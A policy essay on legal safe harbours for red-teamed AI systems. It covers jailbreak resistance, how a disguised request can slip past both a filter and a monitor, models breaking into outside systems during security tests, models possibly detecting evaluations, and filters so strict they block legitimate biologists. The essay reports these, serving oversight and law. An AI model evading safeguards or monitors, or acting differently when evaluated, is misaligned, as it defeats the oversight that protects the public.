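AISI found universal jailbreaks, techniques that override a model's safeguards across many kinds of harmful request, in every system it tested, so it is unrealistic to make unbreakable safeguards the pass mark. The effort required varied enormously. The expert time needed to find a jailbreak for biological misuse rose forty-fold between two models released six months apart. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025) reports an increase from 10 minutes to 7 hours over a similar period.

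A statute could therefore require developers to report, for each kind of harm, how many hours skilled testers needed to get past the safeguards. Davies reports about five hours for biological misuse and ten minutes for other harmful content, so a single average would hide the weaker protection against the latter.

This measure also depends on what developers do. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds* quotes the institute's view that differences in robustness usually come from how much effort and money a company has put into its defences. Davies likewise found little connection between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. A law that rewards resistance would therefore mostly reward a company's work on defences, not its luck in having a capable model.

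The number of hours experts need to break a system is a less reliable guide to its security once attackers can automate the work. In February 2026 AISI announced an automated technique that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. A test would then have to measure computing costs as well as people's time.

Monitoring can protect against rare failures in a way that testing alone cannot. Suppose a criminal needs 1,000 attempts to get what he wants, and a monitor has a 1% chance of catching each one. If the developer closes his account as soon as he is caught, his chance of making all 1,000 attempts is about one in 23,000. Testers can measure a 1% detection rate with a few thousand trials, but would need millions to measure a one-in-a-million failure rate.

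The calculation assumes that the monitor's misses are independent and that the criminal can't open another account, as the Tumbler Ridge attacker did. If the monitor misses a disguised request once, it may miss the same disguise every time. Combining safeguards raises the same problem. A filter and a monitor that each miss one dangerous request in a hundred will together miss one in 10,000 if their failures are unrelated, but possibly one in a hundred if the same disguise gets past both. Testers should therefore try the monitor on requests that got past the filter.

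Safeguards can also fail without anyone noticing. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a commentary on the company's report, describes an eleven-month gap in a classifier, a program that screens for dangerous material. Anthropic had overlooked the gap, which affected its assessment of the risk from known chemical and biological weapons. If the system had passed a red-team test before the gap, that result would have looked valid throughout those months, so a statute should require continuous checks that each safeguard is running.

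### Studies of what the model adds

An uplift study measures how much a model helps people do a dangerous task, or a harmless one that needs similar skills. Researchers usually divide novices at random into two groups, giving one the model and leaving the other with ordinary resources such as the internet. If the groups do equally well, a jailbreak matters less, because it would give a criminal little that they couldn't find elsewhere. This makes uplift studies particularly useful for assessing catastrophic misuse, where showing that a model refused every harmful request in testing proves little.

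Trials that compare novices working with and without a model can be too small to show whether the model helps. If 3 of 20 novices succeed without the model and 5 of 20 with it, the difference could easily be chance. Researchers also can't test the most dangerous steps directly, for ethical and safety reasons.

Some studies instead measure how much a model helps experts. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz quotes Anthropic's November 2026 results for teams working on viruses that infect bacteria and on rare earths. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without Claude Mythos 5.2 would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Opus 5.5. Thirteen of the 16 people in the virus exercise thought they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model. No submission scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility. These are people's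 judgements rather than comparisons with a control group, and experts may gain more or less from a model than novices do. The results suggest that models are becoming more helpful with research, but a court couldn't use them to determine how much the model would add to an amateur's chances of making a weapon.

A company can also reduce measured misuse by refusing nearly everything. In his reply to a critic in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company adopted very strict biological filters after worrying uplift results and apparent attempts at misuse. He conceded that the filters block a significant number of legitimate biologists. A safe harbour that counted only dangerous answers would encourage filters this strict even where the risk did not justify them. Testers should also report how often the system refuses harmless requests.

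### Incident records

Records of real attacks show what criminals try, whereas red-teamers have to guess. But a developer finds only the incidents it looks for. In July 2026, Anthropic disclosed three cases in which its models had broken into outside systems during security evaluations. These were malfunctions, not misuse, but the search for them shows that a clean record can be unreliable. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company had scanned about 141,000 transcripts but missed a set that contained a fourth case. It then widened the search to roughly 481 million and found nothing else as serious.

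A developer that reports no misuse should have to state how many records it searched and how it searched them. An assessor could also plant known examples of misuse in the records to see how many the search finds. If the model's weights are published, there may be no records to search, so an empty incident log would be almost no evidence that misuse hasn't occurred.

### Safety cases and METR's review

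A safety case is an argument that a system is safe in a particular setting, divided into smaller claims with evidence for each. For misuse, a developer might claim that the model gives novices little help with a pathogen, that breaking the filter takes at least 40 expert hours, and that the monitor would close the account before then. A safety case lets an assessor combine evidence that no single test could provide and identify the claim that everything else depends on. AISI published an example for misuse safeguards in May 2025.

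Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has this structure, although the relevant section concerns misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer did not intend) rather than misuse. It makes eight main claims and lists limitations, including the possibility that models detect evaluations more often than Anthropic believes. METR, which evaluates frontier models, reviewed the section in October.

*Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal version of the report. The reviewers' best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, but mainly because its models had limited abilities rather than because of its safeguards or training. They thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment with confidence, and doubted that its methods would detect a higher risk.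 The internal version also included examples, missing from the public one, that made the company's monitoring look weaker than outsiders would have supposed.

A certificate that recorded only "low risk" would have left out the most useful part of this review, the reason the risk was low. A finding that a model is safe because it can't do much damage may not hold for its successor, while a finding based on a strong filter could hold for a more capable model as long as the filter still works. A statute should require the assessor to state which reason supports the certificate.

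The developer and the assessor may disagree. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed one of the company's early-warning thresholds. A safe harbour that depended on staying below such a threshold would need to specify who decides whether a model has crossed it.

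### Which harms testing can certify

The more harm an attack could do, the lower the success rate a legislature can tolerate. If one kind of attack does 1,000 times as much damage as another, its success rate must be 1,000 times lower to keep the expected damage the same, and testers need 1,000 times as many attempts without a success to prove it. If 3,000 attempts are enough for an attack that does $20 million in damage, an equally strict test for one that does $20 billion would take three million.

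Red-teaming can therefore support a certificate covering frequent misuse, such as scam messages or simple malware, provided the tests resemble real attacks. For misuse like the hospital attack, a statute could also require a minimum number of hours of expert testing and proof that monitoring works. For catastrophic misuse, such as creating pathogens, a clean red-team result should count only as ordinary evidence. Any law that gives the result a fixed effect should also require uplift studies, tests of each safeguard and a safety case.

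The statistics therefore support a ceiling like Ball's, which reduces protection for the largest harms, rather than the opposite threshold in Illinois's SB 3444. Neither threshold is a perfect guide, because a common weakness that testers could easily have found might also cause a disaster.

### When certification should expire

A certificate can become outdated even when the model stays the same, because attackers find new techniques. More often, the model or its safeguards change too. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) warn that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. They recommend that auditors state the assumptions behind each finding, and that the finding lapse automatically when an important assumption no longer holds.

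A fixed term is still useful as a backstop, but a year looks too long. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that performance in some areas was doubling every eight months, at which rate it would nearly triple within a year. Six months would match the review interval in the July text of the FRONTIER Act. Before then, a certificate should lapse in any of these cases:

- The developer releases a model that is more capable in the area the certificate covers, or weakens a safeguard.
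- Required monitoring stops working.
- Somebody reproduces a serious bypass, and the developer does not fix it and pass a new test by a short deadline.

The deadline matters because immediate loss of protection would give developers another reason not to look for bypasses. The certificate can also stay valid after a minor update if an automatic rerun of the tests shows no decline. Otherwise, developers that change their models almost every week would be unprotected most of the time.

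A certificate could also cover later models within stated limits. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) describes an early version of this, in which Anthropic argued that its assessment also applied to future models within a specified scope. A misuse statute could define the scope by a model's measured abilities and require the same or stronger safeguards.

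Expiry works less well for published weights, because nobody can recall them. In October 2026 AISI reported that removing dangerous material from the training data of open biological models was effective, but might not survive further training. Testers should therefore examine copies that they have retrained to be dangerous, as well as the version the developer publishes. If protection never expired, victims would bear the risk of later discoveries. If it expired after six months, developers could do little to regain it, but they would at least have to consider that risk before publishing.

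When a model runs on the developer's own servers, the court should examine the safeguards in place at the time of the attack. Suppose the system passed a red-team test in January, the developer loosened a filter in March, and a criminal used the system to attack a hospital in May. The January certificate should protect the developer only if the developer can prove that the filter in use during the attack was at least as strong as the one tested.

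## Whether evaluators can be independent

A certificate is only as reliable as the people who did the testing. Suppose that in January the evaluator had found the trick the criminal later used on the hospital. Reporting it would delay the release by a month and probably lose the evaluator next year's contract, so the evaluator might call the trick a minor weakness or leave it out. Besides money, an evaluator can depend on the developer for access to the systems it tests, and its staff may have worked for the developer or may want to in future.

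### Money, access and staff

In most industries a company chooses and pays its own auditor, so an auditor known to be lenient gets more work. The evaluator METR has largely avoided this problem. According to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, it is funded by donations and takes no payment for evaluations, although developers give it access and free use of their models. In August 2026 METR announced that it had secured about $71 million in commitments in six months (METR's *Updates*), so donations can support at least one substantial evaluator.

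Dependence on access is harder to avoid. An outsider can test the public product, but needs the developer's permission to see unreleased models or internal records. An evaluator that takes no money may still soften a report to keep its access. This is another reason for the compulsory access that Ramakrishnan recommends. Anthropic and OpenAI choose their own reviewers, and both had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, according to the Reuters reporting in NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*.

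The field is also small, and evaluators and developers know each other. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026) quotes METR's admission that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges argues that many of METR's staff would have to step aside if they were accountants, who generally can't audit people they have lived with or dated. Gyges also argues that METR has too few people, and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has.

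METR has nevertheless published unwelcome findings about Anthropic, despite depending on it for access. METR (2026) concluded in May that part of Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion, partly because the report relied on a weak staff survey. In November it said that the company's public August report understated how much AI development was accelerating. But these findings did little more than embarrass Anthropic. Under a safe harbour, a failed assessment could expose a developer to hundreds of millions of dollars in damages, so developers would have much more reason to look for a lenient evaluator.

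### How much an evaluator has to see

Brundage and colleagues propose four levels of assurance to indicate how far readers can rely on an audit. Their contributors include Ball, Weil and Ramakrishnan, as well as staff of METR and other organisations that assess AI companies.

| Level | Length | Main access | What it can establish | Feasible (January 2026 estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | Several versions of one system, with safety filters on or off, and the company's written statements | No glaring problem in that system, if the company's statements are true | Now |
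| 2, moderate | Months | Some model internals, samples of logs, full safety documents, interviews across several teams | Whether the company ran its tests as described, and how its practices work | Early to mid-2026 |
| 3, high | Several years | All models and training data, relevant internal messages, authority to examine anything | Subtler errors, and some deliberate deception | Possibly early 2027 |
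| 4, very high | Continuous | Tamper-evident records, short-notice inspections, several separate audit teams | That the company has not deceived the auditors in any important way | Possibly late 2027 |

Audits at the two lower levels can catch mistakes but are less likely to catch fraud. Brundage and colleagues suggest using the higher levels where companies have strong incentives to cut corners. A safe harbour creates that incentive, because a developer that successfully hid a weakness would be protected from lawsuits over it. By this reasoning, full immunity should wait for audits that nobody could perform when the paper came out. Until then, a legislature could give a lower-level audit a weaker legal effect, such as a rebuttable presumption, and cancel the protection of any developer that misled its evaluator.

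Anthropic's current arrangements fall short of the third level. Six METR employees now have office space, company hardware and roughly the same internal access as Anthropic's own risk assessors, NDTV reports. Anthropic cannot veto their findings, though it can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public. But they still have no access to model architecture, legally privileged material or customer data. For misuse, the lack of customer data is the most serious gap, because criminals' attempts appear in customers' conversations. Without those conversations, an evaluator can't directly check how many attempts the company's monitoring missed.

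The evaluator working most directly on misuse has less freedom than METR. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic has said it will consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights afterwards. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says evaluators need independence and should not hold equity in the company they assess. A misuse statute should also bar developers from blocking publication.

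### METR's redacted assessment

Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with access to data on training, computing power and unreleased models. METR concluded that the company was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR assessed the pace of research rather than misuse, but the terms of the assessment show what a developer can demand in exchange for access.

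Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which says that the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions and disclose whether they depended on the redacted material. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

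Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he said the details were commercially sensitive and could show other developers how to go faster. This is plausible, but outsiders can't judge whether it justified every deletion, and Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time. METR also said much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement as well as its honesty.

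Redaction need not be this heavy. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, states that the companies withheld nothing important to its conclusions except what the report notes.

A judge and a licensing agency can both read confidential evidence without publishing it, so a safe harbour statute could require developers to give them the full evaluation report, and deny protection to any developer that refused. But independent experts would still see only the redacted version, so they would have little chance of noticing an evaluator's mistake.

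### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also need a developer's employees to be willing to talk to them. On 9 October 2026 OpenAI publicly defended its dismissal of three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been its main technical contact with METR during the investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. He wrote that OpenAI told him, only verbally and without details, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026).

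Korbak believed the real reason OpenAI fired him was his repeated warnings that it was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said the company had told him he talked too much to outside safety organisations. He understood this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denied. According to the researchers' letter, he had taken care to remove sensitive details before sharing material (Scripps News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*).

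OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information, and that its investigation found a significant breach of trust beyond what their letter described. It denies that the dismissals had anything to do with raising safety concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also says OpenAI was finalising contracts with outside safety assessors.

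OpenAI has not said publicly what the further breach was, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. Both could be partly true if the researchers shared something in good faith that the company considered secret. Korbak feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. On 22 October METR published the results of a three-week test of OpenAI's internal monitoring that had found several new vulnerabilities, so there was no public sign by then that the relationship had ended.

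Whoever is right, an employee who has watched this dispute may hesitate to answer an evaluator's questions. A statute could require developers to tell staff in writing what they may share with a licensed assessor, and forbid retaliation against anyone who follows those rules. The assessor would have its own duty of confidentiality. METR has separately asked developers to allow private staff interviews, which would help most when an engineer knows something that points to a weakness but nobody has written it down.

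### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on whether different incentives make auditors more honest comes from pollution control. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in Gujarat, India. Industrial plants there had to hire a private auditor to measure their emissions three times a year. Plants and auditors both told the researchers that a plant could buy a report for as little as 10,000 to 15,000 rupees. This was less than the cost of taking the measurements, which suggests that some auditors never took them.

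The sample contained 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. About half stayed in the existing system, and a random draw put the others into a new one with four features:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use it.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work, compared with the 24,000 that other plants typically reported paying.
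- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings at the same place, usually within a couple of weeks and without warning.
- In the second year pay also depended on accuracy. The most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29% of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit. The new system cut that share by 23 percentage points, or about 80%. Audit firms that worked under both systems at once reported more honestly under the new one, so the improvement came from the incentives, not from more honest firms joining the scheme.

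About six months after the last audits, average pollution at the plants in the new system was lower by 0.21 standard deviations, roughly a fifth of the normal spread in readings. The dirtiest plants made the largest cuts, probably because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties for readings far above the limit.

The researchers introduced the changes together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They argue that the changes depend on one another. Random assignment, for instance, does little good if the fee is too low to pay for the measurements.

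### What carries over to AI

An AI developer that chooses its evaluator can reward leniency, just as a textile plant that chooses its auditor can. The old Gujarat system also had many of the safeguards that people now recommend for AI. The state certified the auditors, made them requalify every two years, stopped any firm from auditing a plant more than three years in a row, and could disqualify those who cheated. Nearly three audits in ten were still false, so licensing evaluators, as the FRONTIER Act would, is unlikely to be enough unless someone checks their work.

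Rare weaknesses make an AI evaluator's work harder to check than a pollution inspector's. A chimney that emits too much sulphur dioxide today will probably do so next week, so a second inspector can measure it again. A second evaluator can likewise repeat tests for common weaknesses, and expose a colleague who skipped them and reported no problems. But repeat tests will almost never find a one-in-a-million weakness, so an evaluator who didn't look for it will seem as accurate as one who did. Paying evaluators for accuracy would then reward those who spent the least on testing.

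Inspectors could test evaluators by planting weaknesses for them to find. Duflo and colleagues mention a theoretical scheme by the economist Rahman, in which whoever hires an agent secretly changes something and then sees whether the agent reports it. An inspector could turn off a filter for one narrow kind of request in a test copy of the model and count how many evaluators noticed. This would measure the evaluators' skill and effort, but not how many weaknesses already in the model they had missed. Inspectors could also check that an evaluator ran the tests in its report, if developers kept a frozen copy of the model and the full logs.

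Gujarat also had dozens of audit firms and hundreds of plants. With six developers and three qualified evaluators, random assignment would keep sending the same evaluators back to the same companies, and the two sides could become friendly. Evaluators still couldn't win extra work by being lenient, and that matters more.

### Comparing the remedies

A public body that assigns evaluators and pays them from a levy on developers would do most to reduce financial bias. Paying evaluators the same fee for a pass or a fail would help less on its own, because the developer could still hire a different evaluator next time. Brundage and colleagues call for urgent work on ways of paying auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. They also want standard contract terms that would stop developers from shopping for a favourable auditor.

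Developers' one legitimate objection to random assignment is that they would have to show their secrets to people they had not chosen. METR has disclosed two security incidents in 2026, including the theft of a key that gave access to public models, though it believes the attackers reached nothing sensitive. The public body could address much of this concern by assigning only evaluators that met its security requirements. It would also need separate lists for biology and hacking, since few evaluators are good at both.

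Making evaluators liable for careless work is much more effective when they are assigned at random. Suppose a failing verdict would lose an evaluator $3 million of profit a year for five years, or $15 million in total. If a lenient verdict has a 5% chance of leading to a successful lawsuit against the evaluator, the damages would have to exceed $300 million to outweigh the lost business, and few evaluators could pay that much. If a public body assigns the evaluators, a strict verdict loses them no business, so a much smaller penalty would be enough. The threat Ball proposes, revoking a lenient certifier's licence and with it all its clients' protection, would also be less necessary.

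Cooling-off periods limit how soon people can move between developers and evaluators. Brundage and colleagues want them to apply to moves in both directions. These periods address biases that random assignment does not remove, such as that of an evaluator who hopes for a job at the company, but they also shrink a small workforce. If 40 of the 100 people qualified to assess biological misuse had left a developer within the past two years, a general two-year ban would exclude all 40. Barring them only from assessing their former employer would let them assess other developers. This narrower ban would not remove the bias from some friendships, but it seems the better rule while experts are so scarce.

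The remaining remedy is to protect researchers whom no developer has chosen. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Shayne Longpre and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue people who test their models in good faith or suspend their accounts for it. Legal protection alone would be of limited use, since a researcher who loses her account can't continue the test.

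Progress has been slow. In October 2024 the US Copyright Office declined to exempt this research from the federal ban on breaking digital locks, reasoning that the researchers' difficulties came mainly from companies' control over their own platforms. In January 2026 Brundage and colleagues were still recommending targeted safe harbours for good-faith research and auditing. They proposed protecting only auditors who followed established best practices and warned against leaving a gap in liability.

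Outside researchers can't replace an evaluator with inside access, because they don't see unreleased models or the company's records. But they can recheck some of the evaluator's work, as the engineering colleges did in Gujarat. An evaluator that approves a weak filter takes a bigger risk if hundreds of outsiders may legally test the same filter the following week. The developer needs some way to tell these researchers from attackers, since the criminal in the hospital case also said he was only testing security. It could ask researchers to register in advance and report their findings privately first, and let them publish after a fixed date.

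## What conditional legal protection did in other industries

No safe harbour for red-teamed AI systems has been in force long enough to study. But American legislatures have given other industries comparable conditional legal protection, and researchers have measured the results in a few cases.

People may call these laws successful because victims bring fewer lawsuits, because companies more often meet the laws' conditions (such as following a guideline or keeping records), or because fewer people get hurt. The first two can happen without the third. For example, a law that abolished the hospital's claim would end such lawsuits the day it took effect, but would not change what criminals do.

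### Small aircraft

The strongest evidence of fewer injuries comes from private planes. According to Marginal Revolution's *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (2013), lawsuits had driven Cessna and Beech out of the business and Piper into bankruptcy. Owners could sue over any plane a company had ever built, and thousands from the 1930s and 1940s were still flying. In 1994 Congress barred most product liability suits against makers of planes with fewer than 20 seats once a plane was 18 years old. It did not require the makers to test or repair anything in return.

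Lawsuits against small-plane manufacturers fell after the act. *Product Liability and Moral Hazard* (Helland and Tabarrok, 2008) cites a government report that typical manufacturers faced 900 suits a year at the peak in the early 1980s and 80 in 2001. Some of that drop may have come before the act, but Cessna's chief lawyer estimated in 1997 that new suits were being filed at less than half the rate of the five years before the act. Cessna and Piper also started making small planes again.

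Accidents fell too, even though makers faced less liability. Makers and owners can both prevent crashes, and owners have less reason to do so when they expect compensation. Suppose a $5,000 precaution cuts the chance of a $1 million crash by one percentage point, saving $10,000 on average. An owner who expects the maker to pay 60% of the loss gains only $4,000 from the precaution and skips it. An owner who can't sue gains the full $10,000, so he takes the precaution. Liability has the opposite effect on the maker, so a change in the law normally makes one side more careful and the other less.

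Helland and Tabarrok could separate the two because a plane's design is fixed long before it turns 18. They sampled 20,000 of the roughly 210,000 planes on the federal register between 1982 and 2003, and compared planes over 18 with younger ones before and after the act, adjusting for age, model and year of manufacture. Losing the right to sue cut a plane's chance of an accident by about 11%, from a base of 0.74% a year. Planes that turned 18 after 1994 showed almost the same fall. When the researchers reran the analysis as if the act had passed in 1987, they found no effect, which suggests that ageing alone doesn't explain the result. Comparing only 17-year-old planes with 19-year-old ones gave a fall of about 15%, which was not statistically significant. The version published in 2012 put the main effect at 13.6%, according to Marginal Revolution.

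At 1993 accident levels, an 11% fall means roughly 150 fewer accidents and 58 fewer deaths a year. Owners retired old planes sooner, wore seat belts more and filed more flight plans. They also cut night flying by about two thirds, so part of the gain came from flying less at dangerous times, which is a loss to people who wanted to fly.

The study doesn't show that protecting AI developers would prevent misuse. It holds manufacturers' care constant, so it can't show whether protection makes them careless, which is the main worry about a safe harbour. The people who became more careful had lost the right to sue, and they were often in the plane themselves. The hospital could similarly keep better backups, but the patient who died on the longer drive could do nothing, and the criminal never expected to pay for the damage.

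Congress seems to have seen the difference. AVweb's *GARA* lists the act's exceptions, which include people hurt on the ground and patients on medical flights. A misuse statute modelled on the aircraft law would not bar the hospital's suit. It would also carry over the exception for makers that knowingly mislead the aviation regulator or conceal information from it.

The time limit matters less for AI, since developers replace their models within a year or two. It matters more for published weights, where the five-year limit in the Future of Life Institute's bill would work much like the aircraft rule.

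### Medical guidelines

Safe harbours for doctors look much more like the AI proposal. A doctor who followed an approved clinical guideline gets a defence if the patient sues. In a 2016 review for MedPAC, which advises Congress on the Medicare health programme, Mello and Kachalia found that several states had tried this in the 1990s, but only Maine and Florida had produced any evaluation.

Maine's scheme gave doctors in four specialties an affirmative defence if they chose to join and followed any of 22 guidelines. Between 58% and 90% joined, depending on the specialty. Five years later, insurers had reported one claim in which a doctor used the defence. The guidelines covered only 3–4% of medical practice in the state, and some went out of date. In Florida, where the defence applied to caesarean sections, a fifth of obstetricians signed up, and evaluators knew of no case of its use.

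The Maine scheme changed what doctors did, but not by much. Researchers compared obstetric care under the scheme with earlier care in Maine and with care in Vermont and New Hampshire. Doctors in the scheme improved more than the others at following the guideline on fetal distress, and they documented their compliance more often. Caesarean rates fell no faster than elsewhere. Only one doctor in five reported changing anything, and many said they already followed the guidelines. The researchers did not measure whether mothers or babies were healthier.

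Oregon never had a safe harbour for doctors who followed clinical guidelines, so researchers estimated how one would have affected past malpractice claims there. Kachalia and colleagues' *Greatest impact of safe harbor rule may be to improve patient safety* (2014) reports that it would have changed the result in the doctor's favour in 1% of 266 claims. MedPAC's review gives the sample as 907 claims and the share as below 1%. Guidelines covered only about 15% of the disputed situations, and doctors who had followed one usually won anyway.

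The possible benefit to patients was larger. A guideline applied in about 136 of the 907 cases, and doctors departed from it in roughly half of those. In 63.1% of the departures, reviewers thought that following the guideline could have avoided the injury, according to Becker's ASC's *Medical Malpractice Safe Harbor Better for Patient Safety Than Physician Liability*. That is about 40 patients, or 4.5% of all claims. But those patients would have benefited only if legal protection had persuaded their doctors to follow the guidelines, and a study of old claims can't show that it would have.

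The Oregon safe harbour would have taken little from patients, but it was also narrow. Mello and Kachalia thought blanket immunity unworkable for doctors because somebody has to decide whether the guideline fits the particular patient. Ball's certificate would cover a whole company, and nobody would have to ask whether the certifier had tested for the kind of attack that hurt the hospital, so it would defeat far more claims. A closer copy of the medical rule would protect a developer only if the testers had examined the relevant kind of misuse.

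Medicine also has better standards. *In Defense of Using Medical Practice Guidelines Defensively* (Hall, 2025) gives the example of the national task force on preventive care. Its members must have no substantial conflicts of interest, and it reviews published evidence before advising women how often to have a mammogram. The law also doesn't let a jury second-guess a practice that the medical profession agrees on. AI developers get no such deference, and neither did the tug owners in *The T.J. Hooper*.

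Even with these advantages, following a guideline does not give doctors immunity. The American Law Institute approved its first Restatement of medical malpractice law in 2024. Under it, compliance with an authoritative guideline can be enough for a jury to find that the doctor met the standard of care, but the patient can still rebut that evidence. Departing from one guideline does not by itself prove negligence, because there may be several acceptable treatments.

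The quality of the guideline matters too. In *Adams v. Laboratory Corporation of America*, which Hall discusses, a federal appeals court rejected a set of guidelines because the professional group that wrote them had moved from disinterested science to protecting its members in lawsuits. Mello and Kachalia feared that safe harbours would encourage groups to do this. AI testing standards would face the same pressure if developers helped to write them and passing the tests protected developers from lawsuits.

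### Environmental self-audits

A company that looks for its own pollution violations creates evidence against itself, which is the problem Ramakrishnan describes for AI developers. Under the US Environmental Protection Agency's audit policy, which dates from 1995, a company that finds a violation in a systematic audit can avoid the punitive part of the fine if it reports the violation, normally within 21 days, and corrects it, normally within 60. The agency can still collect whatever the company saved by breaking the law. Repeated violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify.

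In *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (2011), Michael Toffel and Jodi Short compared facilities that reported violations under the policy with similar ones that did not. Regulators afterwards scrutinised the reporting facilities less, yet those facilities improved both their legal compliance and their environmental performance. Their earlier study, *Making Self-Regulation More Than Merely Symbolic* (2010), found that companies were more likely to keep their promises to police themselves when regulators watched them closely, and less likely to when they had poor records.

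This is encouraging, but the facilities chose to report, and managers who volunteer a violation may already have decided to clean up. The Gujarat experiment avoided that problem by assigning plants at random. However, both cases involve pollution, which is much easier to measure than an AI model's weaknesses.

The policy's design may be more useful than its results. Unlike the Texas defence for AI companies, it requires a company to disclose and repair what it finds. The agency gives up only its own penalties, and people living near the plant can still sue for their injuries, so the policy does not support taking away the hospital's claim.

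### The SAFETY Act

The SAFETY Act of 2002 is the federal law closest to a certified safe harbour. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress worried that fear of lawsuits would keep companies from selling new security products. A seller can apply to the Department of Homeland Security, which examines whether the product works. The law also covers services, such as guards at a stadium.

MTLR's *Practicing SAFETY* describes three levels of protection. Ordinary designation caps what the seller owes after an act of terrorism at the amount of insurance the department requires it to carry. A more limited designation is for promising products that still need testing. Certification, the highest level, adds a defence that normally defeats the claim unless the seller misled the department when it applied. JD Supra's *In Search of Immunity* explains that victims can bring only one kind of federal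 lawsuit, and only against the seller. If the department set the insurance at $50 million and an attack did $800 million of damage, the victims would have $50 million to share.

The act has featured prominently in court only once, after a gunman in a Las Vegas hotel fired on a concert in October 2017. More than 2,500 people had brought or threatened claims against the hotel's owner, MGM. In July 2018 the company sued survivors, asking federal courts to declare that it owed them nothing. Experts told the Los Angeles Times that nobody had filed such a suit under the act before (*MGM sues Las Vegas massacre survivors*, 2018). According to Pashkoff's *MGM Asserts the Las Vegas Shooting Was an Act of Terrorism* (2018), MGM relied on its security contractor's approval under the act. It did not claim to hold one itself.

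Lawyers generally understand the act to apply only when the Secretary of Homeland Security has declared an act of terrorism, and the department said it had made no such determination about the shooting (Claims Journal, 2018). This clearly weakened MGM's argument, but no court ruled on it, and MGM agreed in 2019 to a settlement of up to $800 million. Courts appear never to have decided how far the act's protection extends.

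The SAFETY Act therefore provides almost no evidence on lawsuits or injuries. It may well have increased compliance activity. One expert told Claims Journal that the shooting might lead hotels to look into the act's protections. But attacks are so rare that it is hard to tell whether approved products have saved lives.

Congress wanted more scanners and guards in use because their purpose is to stop attackers, so even a generous liability cap might make the public safer, but a cap that leads to wider release of a dual-use AI model could help attackers too. The argument for the SAFETY Act applies best to AI built for defence, such as a system that finds and repairs weaknesses in hospital software.

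The MGM dispute also shows the need for careful drafting. An AI statute should specify whether a developer's certificate protects companies that build on its model. It should also let a court decide whether the protection applies, so that victims don't have to wait for a declaration that an official may never make.

### Paperwork, proof and compensation

Ohio's Data Protection Act of 2018 gives businesses a defence against tort suits over data breaches. A federal act of 1986 limits vaccine makers' liability and provides compensation for people injured by vaccines.

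| Law | What earns the protection | Fewer lawsuits? | More compliance? | Fewer injuries? | What victims have instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft act | The plane's age | Yes | Yes, by owners and pilots | Yes | Nothing, but people on the ground can sue |
| Medical safe harbours | Following an approved guideline | No sign of it | A little, in Maine | Not measured | Nothing |
| Environmental audit policy | Finding, reporting and fixing a violation | Covers fines only | Yes, among volunteers | Not directly measured | Their ordinary claims |
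| SAFETY Act | Government review of the product | Untested | Probably | Not measured | Compulsory insurance, up to a cap |
| Ohio's data law | A written security programme that the business follows | Not measured | Not measured | Not measured | Nothing |
| Vaccine act | A government licence based on safety evidence | Yes | Not shown | Not shown | A compensation fund |

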